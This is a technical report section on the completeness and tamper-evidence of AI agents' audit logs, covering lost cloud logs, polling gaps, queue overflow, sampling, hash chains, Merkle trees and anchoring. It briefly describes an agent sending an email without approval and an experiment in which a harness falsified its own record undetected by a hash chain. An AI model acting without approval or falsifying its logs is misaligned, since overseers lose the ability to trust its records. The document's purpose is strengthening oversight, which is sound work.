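| Azure Healthcare APIs | Exchange of health data | 7 to 20 September |
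| Azure Logic Apps | Automated workflows | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Signing of software | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Business apps and reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Remote desktops | 14 to 29 September |

The services kept running, which made the fault easy to overlook. A customer who polled Azure Monitor during those weeks could have received a valid response with some records missing. In its review, Microsoft reported "gaps or reduced results" in queries and warned that alerts based on the data might also have failed. Switching from push to pull would not have helped customers, because the records were lost before they reached the system customers could query.

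Customers also learned of the fault late. cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), an archived copy of a notice from Microsoft's message centre, lists 3 October as the notice's creation date, four weeks after Microsoft detected the fault. The notice that Business Insider first made public put the gap at 2 to 19 September, but the preliminary review extended it to 3 October for some services. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice-president, said the company had informed all affected customers. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

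Yadav (2022) announced on Microsoft's behalf that a code bug had caused earlier gaps in two types of Azure log data, between 23 and 28 March 2022, and that the gaps would remain after the bug was fixed. Both failures started with a change to Microsoft's own software rather than a network failure, so a company that plans only for network outages will miss much of the risk.

### Records that arrive after the cursor has passed

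A poller can lose records even when nothing fails. Suppose it reads the log once an hour by creation time. At 10:00 it requests everything created between 9:00 and 10:00, stores the results and moves its cursor to 10:00. A record created at 9:58 does not reach the log until 10:03. At 11:00 the poller requests records created from 10:00 onwards, so it misses the late record and will never fetch it.

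Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* warns customers of this problem. Most records appear in its feed within one minute, so Anthropic advises ending each time window at least a minute in the past. A record that takes longer to appear can still be missed, because later windows don't cover its timestamp. To catch these records, Anthropic recommends overlapping each window with the previous one by a few minutes or periodically querying an older window again.

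With a five-minute overlap, the second poll in the example would request records from 9:55 to 11:00 and find the one from 9:58. The poller would also receive the other records from those five minutes a second time, which is harmless if it removes duplicates by identifier. Without unique identifiers, the overlap would still recover the missing record, but the poller would count the others twice.

An overlap works only if it is longer than the delay. If a harness spends six hours cut off from the server and then uploads its backlog under the original creation times, a five-minute overlap will miss nearly all of it. To catch such records, the poller can query the past day again every night and the past month every few weeks. Alternatively, the log server can number records in order of arrival, and the poller can use that number as its cursor. A late record then gets a high number, and the poller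 finds it in its next round whatever its creation time. This works only if records become visible in numerical order. If record 501 appears before record 500, a poller that has moved its cursor to 501 will miss record 500.

Using a record's identifier as the cursor, rather than a time window, may not prevent missed records. Anthropic sorts its feed by creation time and uses the identifier only to break ties, so a customer who requests everything newer than the last record read would presumably still miss a record that appears late. Anthropic also notes that one category, security posture activities, can take longer than a minute to appear.

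### Telling silence from failure

If the insurer's log server receives no error records for a day, the agents may have made no errors, or the connection may be down. A server that polls for records has a slight advantage over one that waits for them to be pushed, because an unanswered request is a warning.

A heartbeat can reveal a dead connection even when there are no incidents to report. The harness sends a short message every five minutes, and the server raises an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive, so it would detect a dead connection within 15 minutes. Microsoft took more than two days to detect the 2024 fault in its logging agent, but an ordinary heartbeat might not have been any quicker. Only the uploading part of the agent froze, so heartbeats sent by another part would have kept arriving while the logs did not. To detect this kind of failure, a heartbeat has to go through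 the same queue and upload code as the records.

Anthropic's feed offers a partial substitute. Every request to its compliance interface adds a record to the feed, so a customer's poller can look for the record of its previous request. If that record is missing, either the feed or the poller has a problem. This tests only one type of record, and other types may fail separately.

Heartbeats show that the channel works but not that every record got through, so the server can use sequence numbers to detect missing records. If the harness numbers its records consecutively and the server receives 8,410, 8,411 and 8,413, the server can ask the harness to resend 8,412. With numbering alone, the server can't detect a loss at the end of the series until a later record arrives. It can detect the loss sooner if each heartbeat includes the latest number. If a heartbeat gives 8,415 and the server's last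 record is 8,413, two records are missing or still on their way.

A harness that restarts its numbering from 1 after a crash can make new records look like old ones, so each run also needs an identifier. If the server receives only some types of record, each type needs its own series, or the numbers received will have gaps even when nothing is lost. The harness also has to number each record before it can be lost. If it numbers records only as it sends them, any lost from the buffer beforehand will leave no gap.

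Reconciliation is a scheduled comparison between what the sender sent and what the receiver has. At 200 events a minute, the insurer's harness produces 288,000 records a day. Suppose the server has only 287,940 for Tuesday. The two sides compare hourly totals, find that all 60 missing records date from between 14:00 and 15:00, and exchange lists of identifiers for that hour. The harness then resends the missing records. It can do this only if it still has them, which is a reason to keep copies until the day's totals agree rather than delete them as soon as the server acknowledges them.

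Totals can also agree by accident, as when the server is missing one record and has another one twice. Removing duplicates before counting fixes that case, and comparing full lists of identifiers is safer still. None of these checks can detect an event that the harness never recorded. If a harness discards rejected tool calls without recording them, as SWE-agent did, its sequence numbers will still have no gaps and its daily totals will still match.

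Reports to a regulator have the same ambiguity as messages to a log server. If a company files no incident reports for a year, it may have had no incidents, or its reporting process may have broken down. A required monthly statement, even one reporting zero incidents, would serve as a heartbeat, showing that somebody is still responsible for reporting, though not that they have counted correctly.

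### What the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both document how business customers can poll stored audit records. OpenAI offers log files that each cover a fixed period. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) calls these files immutable and gives their delay as "minutes-level latency". Anthropic offers a feed of individual records.

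| | OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform | Anthropic's Activity Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retrieves | Log files | Individual records |
| Usual delay | Minutes | Up to one minute |
| Records remain available for | 30 days | Six years |
| Cursor | End time of the last file, in OpenAI's sample script | Identifier of a record; customers can use time windows instead |
| Duplicates | Sample script does not remove them | Customer removes them by identifier |

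The biggest practical difference is how long a customer has to recover from an outage. If a customer's poller stops working and nobody notices for 35 days, OpenAI's files from the first five days of the outage will be gone because of its 30-day limit, while everything in Anthropic's feed will still be available. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who need records for longer to download them continuously. Fivetran's connector, which copies the logs into a customer's own database, can also reach back only 30 days, according to its *OpenAI Compliance Platform*.

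Catching up is unlikely to take long with Anthropic's feed. It returns up to 5,000 records per request and accepts 600 requests a minute across an organisation. The 72,000 records from the six-hour outage would need 15 requests.

OpenAI (2025) published a sample script that lists the available files, downloads them one by one and stops if the server returns an error. Stopping is better than continuing with missing data, but the user must choose where the next run starts. The example commands request the past day's files. If a customer ran such a command daily and one run failed, the next would leave a day's gap. The customer could still fill the gap within 30 days, if somebody noticed it. OpenAI presents the script as an example, so a finished version would need to save its cursor and remove duplicates.

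With one exception, Anthropic's feed starts only when an organisation enables it, and the company does not fill in earlier activity, so enabling it after an incident is too late to capture that incident. OpenAI promises an immutable record of administrative activity in the audit logs of its API Platform, a separate product, and its Admin API offers no way to delete data logged for audit or security. These measures protect existing records but do not guarantee that every event is recorded.

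Anthropic is more explicit about delivery, telling customers to treat the feed as at-least-once, so a correct pass through all the pages returns every record at least once. But it also warns that records can arrive late. A single pass returns only what is in the feed at the time, and a series of passes without overlap can still leave gaps. The feed includes no total count or checksum (a short code calculated from the data, used to detect differences between copies), so customers have no figure from Anthropic to reconcile against. Anthropic suggests that customers log where each export started and ended, how many records it returned and when it ran. These logs are useful evidence of what the customer retrieved, but they can't establish how many records there should have been.

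As of 24 September 2026, Anthropic leaves file names and titles blank or omits them in records about files, project documents and artifacts, including records made before that date. A customer who saved one of these records in August and fetches it again in October may find the same identifier but no file name or title. The difference would look like tampering, although the provider's policy change caused it. The customer's older copy may also be the only remaining record of a deleted file's name.

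Microsoft extended the default retention of its Purview audit logs from 90 to 180 days after criticism over a 2023 intrusion, according to Help Net Security. This gives a customer's poller about six months to retrieve records it missed, but it cannot retrieve records that did not reach Microsoft's storage, as happened to some in September 2024.

All such promises are also limited to the records the feed covers. Anthropic's compliance interface leaves out the prompts and responses of applications that use the Claude API with an API key, which is how a company would typically connect its own agent. If the insurer had built its mail agent that way, it could poll the feed without missing a record and still never find the repair shop's request.

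## Events lost under heavy load

A log can lose records even when every connection works, if the records arrive faster than the server can store them. Suppose a hailstorm hits, and for ten minutes the insurer's agents produce 100 events a second instead of the usual three or so. The log server can store 60 a second. The backlog grows by 40 records a second, and the harness usually keeps it in a queue in memory. Once the queue is full, the harness must discard records, slow the agents down or find more space.

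### What happens when the queue is full

If the queue has room for 2,048 records, it fills after 51 seconds. What the insurer has in its log after the storm then depends on the overflow policy:

| Policy | Effect on the log or the agents | Lost, of 60,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agents until there is room | Log complete, but the same work takes about 16 minutes | 0 |
| Drop new records | Complete for the first 51 seconds, then four in ten missing | About 22,000 |
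| Drop old records | Complete for the first 31 and last 20 seconds, four in ten missing in between | About 22,000 |
| Sample half of the agents' runs | Half of the runs complete, the others absent | About 30,000 |
| Write the backlog to disk | Log complete about seven minutes after the rush ends | 0, if the disk has room |

Blocking is also called backpressure, because a slow server slows everything that feeds it. It loses no records, but logging problems then disrupt the service, and if the log server stops altogether, so do the agents. The insurer could probably tolerate answering its mail six minutes late. For an agent that pays out claims, a deployer might even prefer a late payment to an unrecorded one.

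Dropping four in ten records leaves more than four in ten runs incomplete, because it removes individual records rather than whole runs. If a run produces ten records and each has an independent 60% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. An investigator would have some records from nearly every run but a complete set from almost none. Sampling by run loses more records in this example, but it keeps half of the runs complete.

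Writing to disk works well for a temporary surge. If the agents kept producing 100 events a second, the disk would eventually fill up too, and the insurer would have to choose among the other four policies.

OpenTelemetry's software, which many deployers use for their traces, drops records by default when its queue is full. The *Environment Variable Specification* sets the default queue at 2,048 spans and the largest batch at 512, with five seconds between exports of spans and one second between exports of log records. In the Go version, a full queue drops spans unless the developer sets BlockOnQueueFull, according to a comment in *batch_span_processor.go*. Two of OpenTelemetry's design principles are that a monitoring library should not block the user's application by default and should not use unlimited memory, so a queue in memory has to drop records when it fills.

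Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, makes the choice differently. According to Ac6's *Blocking the Log Processing Thread*, it drops older messages by default, but a developer can have it drop newer ones or block instead. The page advises against blocking except in advanced uses.

At the insurer's normal 200 events a minute, a queue of 2,048 places would take about ten minutes to fill if exports stopped. Under heavy load it fills much faster. If an export hangs for the default time limit of 30 seconds while 100 spans a second arrive, the queue receives 3,000 spans and loses about 950, even if it started empty. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* suggests a queue of 4,096 to 8,192 in production. Either size would survive that hung export, but if exports stopped during the hailstorm, even the larger queue would be full in under three and a half minutes.

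A single span can also overflow. By default it holds at most 128 events, so if a harness wrote an agent's 200 messages into one span as events, 72 would be dropped. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires the software to make the number of dropped events available to exporters, so an investigator can at least learn that 72 are missing.

Counting dropped records also helps when queues fill up. OpenSearch points to two counters, one for dropped spans and one for dropped log records, in the Collector, OpenTelemetry's program for receiving and forwarding data. Documentation for the Rust version of OpenTelemetry, hosted on Mintlify, describes software that counts dropped logs and writes the total to the log at shutdown. That total is better than no record, but it doesn't show whether the losses were spread over a month or happened in a single hour, and a crash could presumably erase it along with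 the queue.

### How much a queue loses on average

Queueing theory gives the loss for a simple case. Let $r$ be the rate at which records arrive divided by the rate at which the server can store them. Let $K$ be the largest number of records the system can hold, including the one it is storing. Over a long period, the queue grows from $n$ records to $n+1$ as often as it shrinks back again, which makes $n+1$ records $r$ times as likely as $n$. The probabilities for 0 to $K$ records have to add up to 1, and this determines how often the queue is full. The system loses any record that arrives at such a moment:

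$$P(\text{lost}) = \frac{(1-r)\,r^K}{1-r^{K+1}} \qquad \text{for } r \neq 1$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, the loss is $1/(K+1)$.

With $K = 10$, a system at 80% of its capacity ($r = 0.8$) loses about 2.3% of its records, and one at 150% ($r = 1.5$) loses about 34%. Lengthening the queue to $K = 2{,}048$ almost eliminates the loss at 80%, but the loss at 150% is still 33% because the server can store only two of every three records that arrive.

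Theorists call this model M/M/1/K. It assumes that records arrive independently at a steady average rate, that storage times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single server stores records one at a time. The agents' records badly violate the first assumption, because one run can write a dozen records within seconds and one hailstorm can start thousands of runs.

The formula can be far off when the load varies as much as it does during the insurer's day. Over the 24 hours that include the storm, the agents produce about 346,000 events, or four a second on average, which is only 7% of what the server can store. For $r = 0.07$, the formula predicts practically no loss even with ten places in the queue. With 2,048 places and a policy of dropping, the insurer loses about 22,000 records, more than 6% of the day's total. The formula is still useful when the load is roughly constant,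 such as during the ten minutes of the storm or the quiet hours around it, but not for an average over both.

### When losses coincide with incidents

An average loss rate is also misleading when incidents are more common during overload. Suppose the two rates above apply to two kinds of period: the log loses 2.3% of records in normal periods and 34% in overloaded ones. Only 5% of events happen during overload, but half of all incidents do. Then

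$$\text{events lost} = 0.95 \times 2.3\% + 0.05 \times 34\% \approx 4\%$$

$$\text{incidents lost} = 0.5 \times 2.3\% + 0.5 \times 34\% \approx 18\%$$

The insurer could truthfully tell a regulator that its log captures 96% of events, although it is missing nearly one incident in five.

The 50% is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect some overlap. An agent stuck in a loop, making the same tool call thousands of times, causes an incident and an overload at once. Overload can also make systems fail. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models. It attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the software that executes the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. The inference-engine class also includes resource exhaustion, but its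 crashes and memory leaks may be unrelated to load. The classification lists missing telemetry (gaps in the monitoring data) as a separate cause of incidents.

Those were reliability failures, so they make the overlap plausible for outages but provide little evidence of it for mistakes like an agent forwarding a file to the wrong person. The insurer's original email could have gone out when load was low.

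Sekar, Kimm and Aich point out in *eAudit* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) that attackers may time an attack for a period of heavy load, or generate the load themselves with activity that looks harmless. If a full queue drops new records, the attacker would have to flood it before acting. If it drops old records instead, the attacker would have to act first, then flood the queue before the record of the attack leaves it.

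One defence is to give the most important records their own queue. In the hailstorm, perhaps five of the 100 events a second are outgoing emails. The server can easily store those five, and it loses some of them only because they share a queue with 95 routine records. Sekar and colleagues' audit tool has a similar feature. Users can give each type of operation one of 256 weights, and the tool immediately passes on records of the operations that attackers typically need. The feature was meant to leave attackers less time to delete those records from memory, but a server could use the same ranking to choose which records to keep in an overload.

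### Sampling before and after the outcome

A deployer that samples discards records on purpose, usually to save storage. OpenTelemetry's default is to keep every trace, so sampling happens only if somebody turns it on. If the deployer keeps each trace with probability $s$, and an incident left $n$ traces that it samples independently, the chance of having at least one of them is

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - (1-s)^n$$

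With 1% sampling, an incident that produces a single trace has a 1% chance of appearing in the log. If an incident produces 100 traces and each is sampled independently, the chance that the log keeps at least one is about 63%. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for studying a fault that affects thousands of customers, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but very poorly for finding one misdirected email. If the harness makes one sampling decision for a whole conversation and applies it to all 100 traces, the chance falls back to 1%. Even when the log keeps one trace of 100, that trace proves that something happened without showing how widespread it was.

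The harness can make the decision when a trace begins (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling). Head sampling is cheap, since the harness never has to store or send the traces it rejects, but at that point nobody knows how the run will turn out. Tail sampling can take the outcome into account. Suppose the insurer's agents complete 10,000 runs in a day, and in ten of them an agent sends an email without approval:

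| Method | Runs kept | Incidents kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 100 | 0.1 of 10 |
| Tail sampling: every run with an error, plus 1% of the rest | About 100, plus the errors | 0.1 of 10 |
| Tail sampling: every run that sent mail without an approval number, plus 1% of the rest | About 110 | 10 of 10 |

The rule in the second row is the most worrying because it keeps every error but discards 99% of runs like these ten, which produced no errors. How well tail sampling captures incidents depends on how well someone guessed in advance what they would look like. The third rule also works only if the trace includes the approval number.

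Tail sampling doesn't relieve an overloaded queue either, because every span still has to reach the program that decides which runs to keep. That program also has to hold all of a run's spans until the run ends. An agent may work for hours, so the program needs either a lot of memory or a time limit, and with a limit it may decide whether to keep a run before the harmful step happens. Even with a good rule, the 1% sample of ordinary runs is worth keeping because it gives investigators some chance of finding incidents that no rule anticipated. Since the sampling rate is known, they can also multiply counts from the sample by 100 to estimate how often something happens in ordinary runs.

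### Measured losses in audit tools

Most measurements of record loss under heavy load come from ordinary computing, particularly from tests of tools that record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. Sekar and colleagues tested four such tools on a two-core machine. One workload, Postmark, simulates a mail server. They chose it partly because they could calculate in advance how many calls it would make, and they ran only one copy to avoid overloading the tools.

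Two research tools lost most of the events, CamFlow about 66% and ProvBPF about 98%. To check that speed was the cause, Sekar and colleagues inserted pauses into the workload, and the losses shrank as it slowed down. CamFlow captured everything only when the workload ran about 16 times slower, and Sysdig, a widely used tool, when it ran about three times slower. Auditd, the standard Linux tool, lost nothing, but it made programs wait until it could keep up, so the Postmark benchmark took about eight times as long. An operator faced with that delay might well turn the logging off.

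On a 12-core machine with heavier workloads, Sysdig lost over 95% of events at worst, but almost none while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, which takes a lot of computation but relatively few system calls. Sekar and colleagues' own tool, eAudit, lost none in any test, including one with about 17 million calls a second. They achieved this by reducing the work needed to handle each record, rather than by enlarging the main buffer. They found that a larger buffer reduced losses in short runs but not in long ones, as the formula would suggest for $r > 1$. An average eAudit record takes 17 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd, and eAudit collects about 100 records on each processor core before passing them on together. When they switched this grouping off, losses rose to as much as 60%.

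Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested eAudit again on a different machine, alongside tools that add a cryptographic tag so that later changes to the log show. They ran 16 threads at once and repeated each test 30 times. The table gives the average share of log data lost in four of their seven workloads:

| Workload | QuickLog2 (tagged) | eAudit with tags added | eAudit | Nitro (tagged) |
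|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

eAudit's losses are small here, but they aren't the zero that its developers measured. Nitro is Zhao and colleagues' own tool, so its figures need the same kind of outside check. The two studies also seem to disagree about auditd. Zhao and colleagues blame QuickLog2's losses on auditd, which it extends and which they say discards records under load, whereas Sekar and colleagues found that auditd lost nothing. Differences in load and settings may explain this, since Sekar and colleagues measured auditd with a single copy of each workload.

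Adding tags to eAudit to make tampering detectable, without redesigning the tool, raised the share of data lost on the mail-server workload from 1.9% to 35.7%, because protecting each record slowed the tool down. Nitro avoids most of this loss by letting each processor core tag its own records and by moving records out of memory less often.

A variant, Nitro-R, removes repeated records before tagging them. Zhao and colleagues report zero loss for it, but under a wider definition that counts only the loss of "effective" data. In the stress tests it discarded about 88% of redundant records. That makes sense when a program reads the same file repeatedly, but it could be a mistake in an agent's log, where two identical emails sent a second apart are two events. Zhao and colleagues recommend the plain version for financial platforms and critical infrastructure.

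These percentages don't carry over to the insurer's usage log, because an agent waits seconds for each model response and produces a few records a minute, not millions a second, although a record that contains a whole email is far larger than 17 bytes. The percentages apply more directly when a deployer runs an audit tool underneath an agent to record what its commands do to the machine. A programming agent that compiles software creates much the same load as the test in the last row of the table, where QuickLog2 lost almost a third of the data.

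There seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how much AI agents' own logs lose under load. Load did not cause the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records. Vendors already build compliance products on this kind of logging. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's platform, which turns OpenTelemetry traces into evidence packages for the EU's AI Act and attaches a fingerprint to the content. If a deployer kept the default queue and it overflowed during a hailstorm, the package could be missing thousands of spans, and the fingerprint would not show it.

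## What a tamper-evident log proves

The fingerprint in such an evidence package is like a checksum, a short code that changes if the content does. A tamper-evident log uses fingerprints to cover a whole series of records. It can't stop anyone from changing a record, but it can make the change detectable. A small example shows when this works.

### A hash chain on four records

Suppose the insurer's harness writes four short records about the email to the repair shop. It calculates a toy fingerprint for each record by multiplying the previous record's fingerprint by 7, adding the number of letters in the new record, and keeping the last two digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from 0.

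| Record | Letters | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request received | 15 | 7 × 0 + 15 = 15 | 15 |
| 2. Approval missing | 15 | 7 × 15 + 15 = 120 | 20 |
| 3. Email sent | 9 | 7 × 20 + 9 = 149 | 49 |
| 4. Task closed | 10 | 7 × 49 + 10 = 353 | 53 |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which each record stores its own fingerprint and the previous record's. A verification program recalculates the chain of fingerprints from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

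Now a manager changes record 2 to "Approval given", which has 13 letters. What the verifier finds depends on how thorough he is:

- **He changes only the text.** The verifier calculates 7 × 15 + 13 = 118 and gets 18, but the record holds 20. The check fails at record 2.
- **He also replaces the 20 in record 2 with 18.** Record 2 now passes, but record 3 still gives its predecessor's fingerprint as 20. The check fails at record 3.
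- **He recalculates everything from record 2 onwards.** The fingerprints become 15, 18, 35 and 55, and every check passes.

The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises and logs agents' tool calls, reports the first two failures under different names, which helps an investigator work out what somebody did. It reports nothing in the third case.

The toy fingerprint is far too weak for real use. "Approval granted" has 15 letters, just like "Approval missing", so that change would leave every fingerprint as it was. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which finding two texts with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. If $r_i$ is the text of record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the fingerprints are

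$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where the double bar means that the program joins the two pieces before hashing them.

The idea of linking records in this way goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove when a document existed, and they modeled their scheme on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a page later. In their scheme, a time-stamping service includes information from the previous certificate in each new one. They thought the only possible fraud was to make a fake chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. The manager's third attempt is a fraud of this kind, and it takes very little effort when one company controls the log.

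### Signatures

A digital signature makes the third attempt harder. The signer calculates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the harness signs every fingerprint, a thief who rewrites a stolen log file will fail the check because he lacks the key. But the insurer has the key and can sign a rewritten chain as easily as the original, so its signature proves to a regulator only that the records came from the insurer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a system that seals records of agent runs, and acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

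An intruder who takes over the machine may also get the key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with this by changing the key after every record. The machine shares its first key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After writing each record, the machine replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over after record 500 can't forge any of the first 500. The trusted computer can derive every key from the first one and check the whole log.

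*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of their paper, describes the limits of the scheme. Once an intruder takes over the machine, they control what it logs from then on. Cryptography also can't prevent anyone from deleting records, which would take something like a paper printout or a write-once disk. It can reveal the deletion, but only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer. The scheme also assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start, but an insurer that expected to rewrite its log could keep a copy of the first key.

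Most agent logs lack even these protections. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found no cryptographic tamper evidence in any of them.

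### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain requires the other records. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the records' fingerprints in pairs until a single fingerprint, the root, represents all the records.

In the toy method, each record's own fingerprint is its number of letters: 15, 15, 9 and 10. A pair is combined by multiplying the left number by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. Records 1 and 2 give 20, records 3 and 4 give 73, and those two results give 7 × 20 + 73 = 213, so the root is 13. To prove that "Email sent" is in the log, the insurer supplies that record along with the 10 from record 4 and the 20 from the first pair. The regulator calculates 73 and then 13, without seeing any other record. If the manager had changed record 2 to "Approval given", the root would be 99 instead of 13.

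The number of fingerprints in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so proofs stay small even for huge logs. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of 80 million events in which a proof for one event took 3 KB, while a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. Records can also be added to their tree, and the log's owner can prove that today's version contains everything in last week's, in the same order.

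Small proofs help with privacy because the insurer can show an investigator one customer's record without disclosing the rest. Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-evident log, because erasing an old message would normally break the fingerprints that depend on it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its chain from a fingerprint of the content rather than the content itself, so it can erase an old message but keep the row, and the chain still verifies.

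### What anchoring adds

In anchoring, the log's owner gives a dated fingerprint of the log to a second party. If the regulator had received "four records, fingerprint 53" on Monday evening, the manager's rewritten chain would fail a check on Tuesday because it ends in 55. The owner can also publish the fingerprint. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has run a chain based on Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, with its current hash printed in the *New York Times*.

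Instead of recalculating an unanchored chain, the manager could delete records 3 and 4, which removes the email and leaves the remaining fingerprints, 15 and 20, correct. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening system for genome-editing plans that keeps a hash-chained log, makes the general point that removing records from the end of a valid chain always leaves a valid chain. A verifier therefore needs to get the latest fingerprint and the number of records from outside the log. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a special closing record, so that a log without one is visibly unfinished, but this protects a log only once it has closed.

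The insurer could also fork the log by keeping two versions of it. It could give its auditor the chain that ends in 53 and the regulator the one that ends in 55. Both chains would verify, so neither reader would have reason to suspect anything until they compared chains.

| What the insurer does | Chain alone | Chain with an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a record and leaves the rest | Exposed, unless it is the last record and its fingerprint is updated too | Exposed, if the anchor covers the record |
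| Cuts off the end | Not exposed | Exposed, if the anchor covers the missing records |
| Recalculates the chain | Not exposed | Exposed, if the anchor covers a changed record |
| Shows two readers different versions | Not exposed | Exposed, if both readers use the same anchor |
| Writes a false record at the start | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Never writes the record | Not exposed | Not exposed |

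The condition in the fourth row is needed because the insurer could privately send one fingerprint to its auditor and another to the regulator, and both versions of the log would pass. Crosby and Wallach therefore propose that auditors exchange the fingerprints they receive, or that the log's owner publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the harness wrote it when the event happened. If the insurer anchors its log every hour on the hour and the email goes out at 10:03, the manager has 57 minutes to rewrite the record before anyone outside holds a fingerprint of it. If the insurer destroys the log, the regulator can use the fingerprint to show that the log existed, but not to recover its contents.

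Several designs from 2026 leave anchoring to whoever installs them. *aiAuthZ* supplies the latest fingerprint so that operators can store it elsewhere. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, leaves anchoring to future work, and BioFirewall can connect to an outside store but doesn't run one. A buyer of such a product labeled "tamper-evident" should ask who holds the anchor, because without one the vendor's customer can rewrite its own log.

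### The Agent Flight Recorder test

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built an audit log for AI agents in five configurations to measure what each layer contributes. Each configuration adds one layer to the previous one: plain text records, structured records, a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and an anchor for every tree on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls).

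They generated a log of 10,000 synthetic events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread evenly through the log and the last two. At each position they edited a record, deleted one, reordered records or started a forked version. The table gives the share of attacks that the verifier detected:

| Configuration | Edits | Deletions | Reorderings | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
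| Structured records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed tampering at one tested position in ten, the final record, because no later record stores its fingerprint. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions were tested. If Bindschaedler and colleagues had attacked all 10,000, the chain would presumably have missed one in 10,000. But somebody covering up a recent incident would want to change the end of the log.

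The Merkle trees revealed the change to the final record because the tree for that batch already existed. The test log's 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of 100, leaving no unfinished batch. A real log would usually have up to 99 recent records that no tree covers yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that after an intruder has taken over the machine, detecting the removal of records from the end of the log requires copies on another machine.

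The last column is the most informative if the log's owner is dishonest. It covers forks, which are chains that somebody has recalculated from some point onwards, as the manager did in his third attempt. The chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, while comparison with the anchors detected all of them. Each attack ran once per position on artificial data, so these results confirm how the mechanisms work but don't estimate how often real tampering would be detected.

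Neither processing time nor price is a good reason to leave the layers out. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of it. At the lower price, the insurer's 288,000 daily records would cost less than $7 a day. They also say a time-stamping authority may be simpler where both sides agree in advance whom to trust, and an insurer and its regulator probably could.

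### Why sealing cannot establish completeness

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. Their recorder protects the events that reach it and can't detect one that bypasses it. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn this limit into a proof, with the following premises:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action but never records one that it did not take.
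- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter those records.
- The auditor follows a sound rule, one that confirms a claim only when it is true and rejects it only when it is false.

A tamper-evident log can't prove that somebody approved every email the insurer's agent sent on Monday. If the agent sends two emails with approval and a third without it, and the harness records only the first two, the log is identical to the one it would have produced if the agent had sent only those two. The fingerprints, signatures, Merkle root and regulator's anchor are also identical, because the insurer calculates all of them from the records in the log.

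An auditor who has only these records must reach the same verdict on both Mondays. The claim is true on the first and false on the second, so a sound rule has to leave it undecided. More checks on the same records can't help, because they all still pass when an event was never recorded.

The first premise, that the insurer cannot invent records, favors the company. Without it the result would be stronger, because even more histories would fit the same log. Experimental evidence is consistent with this. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the hash chain verified in all of them.

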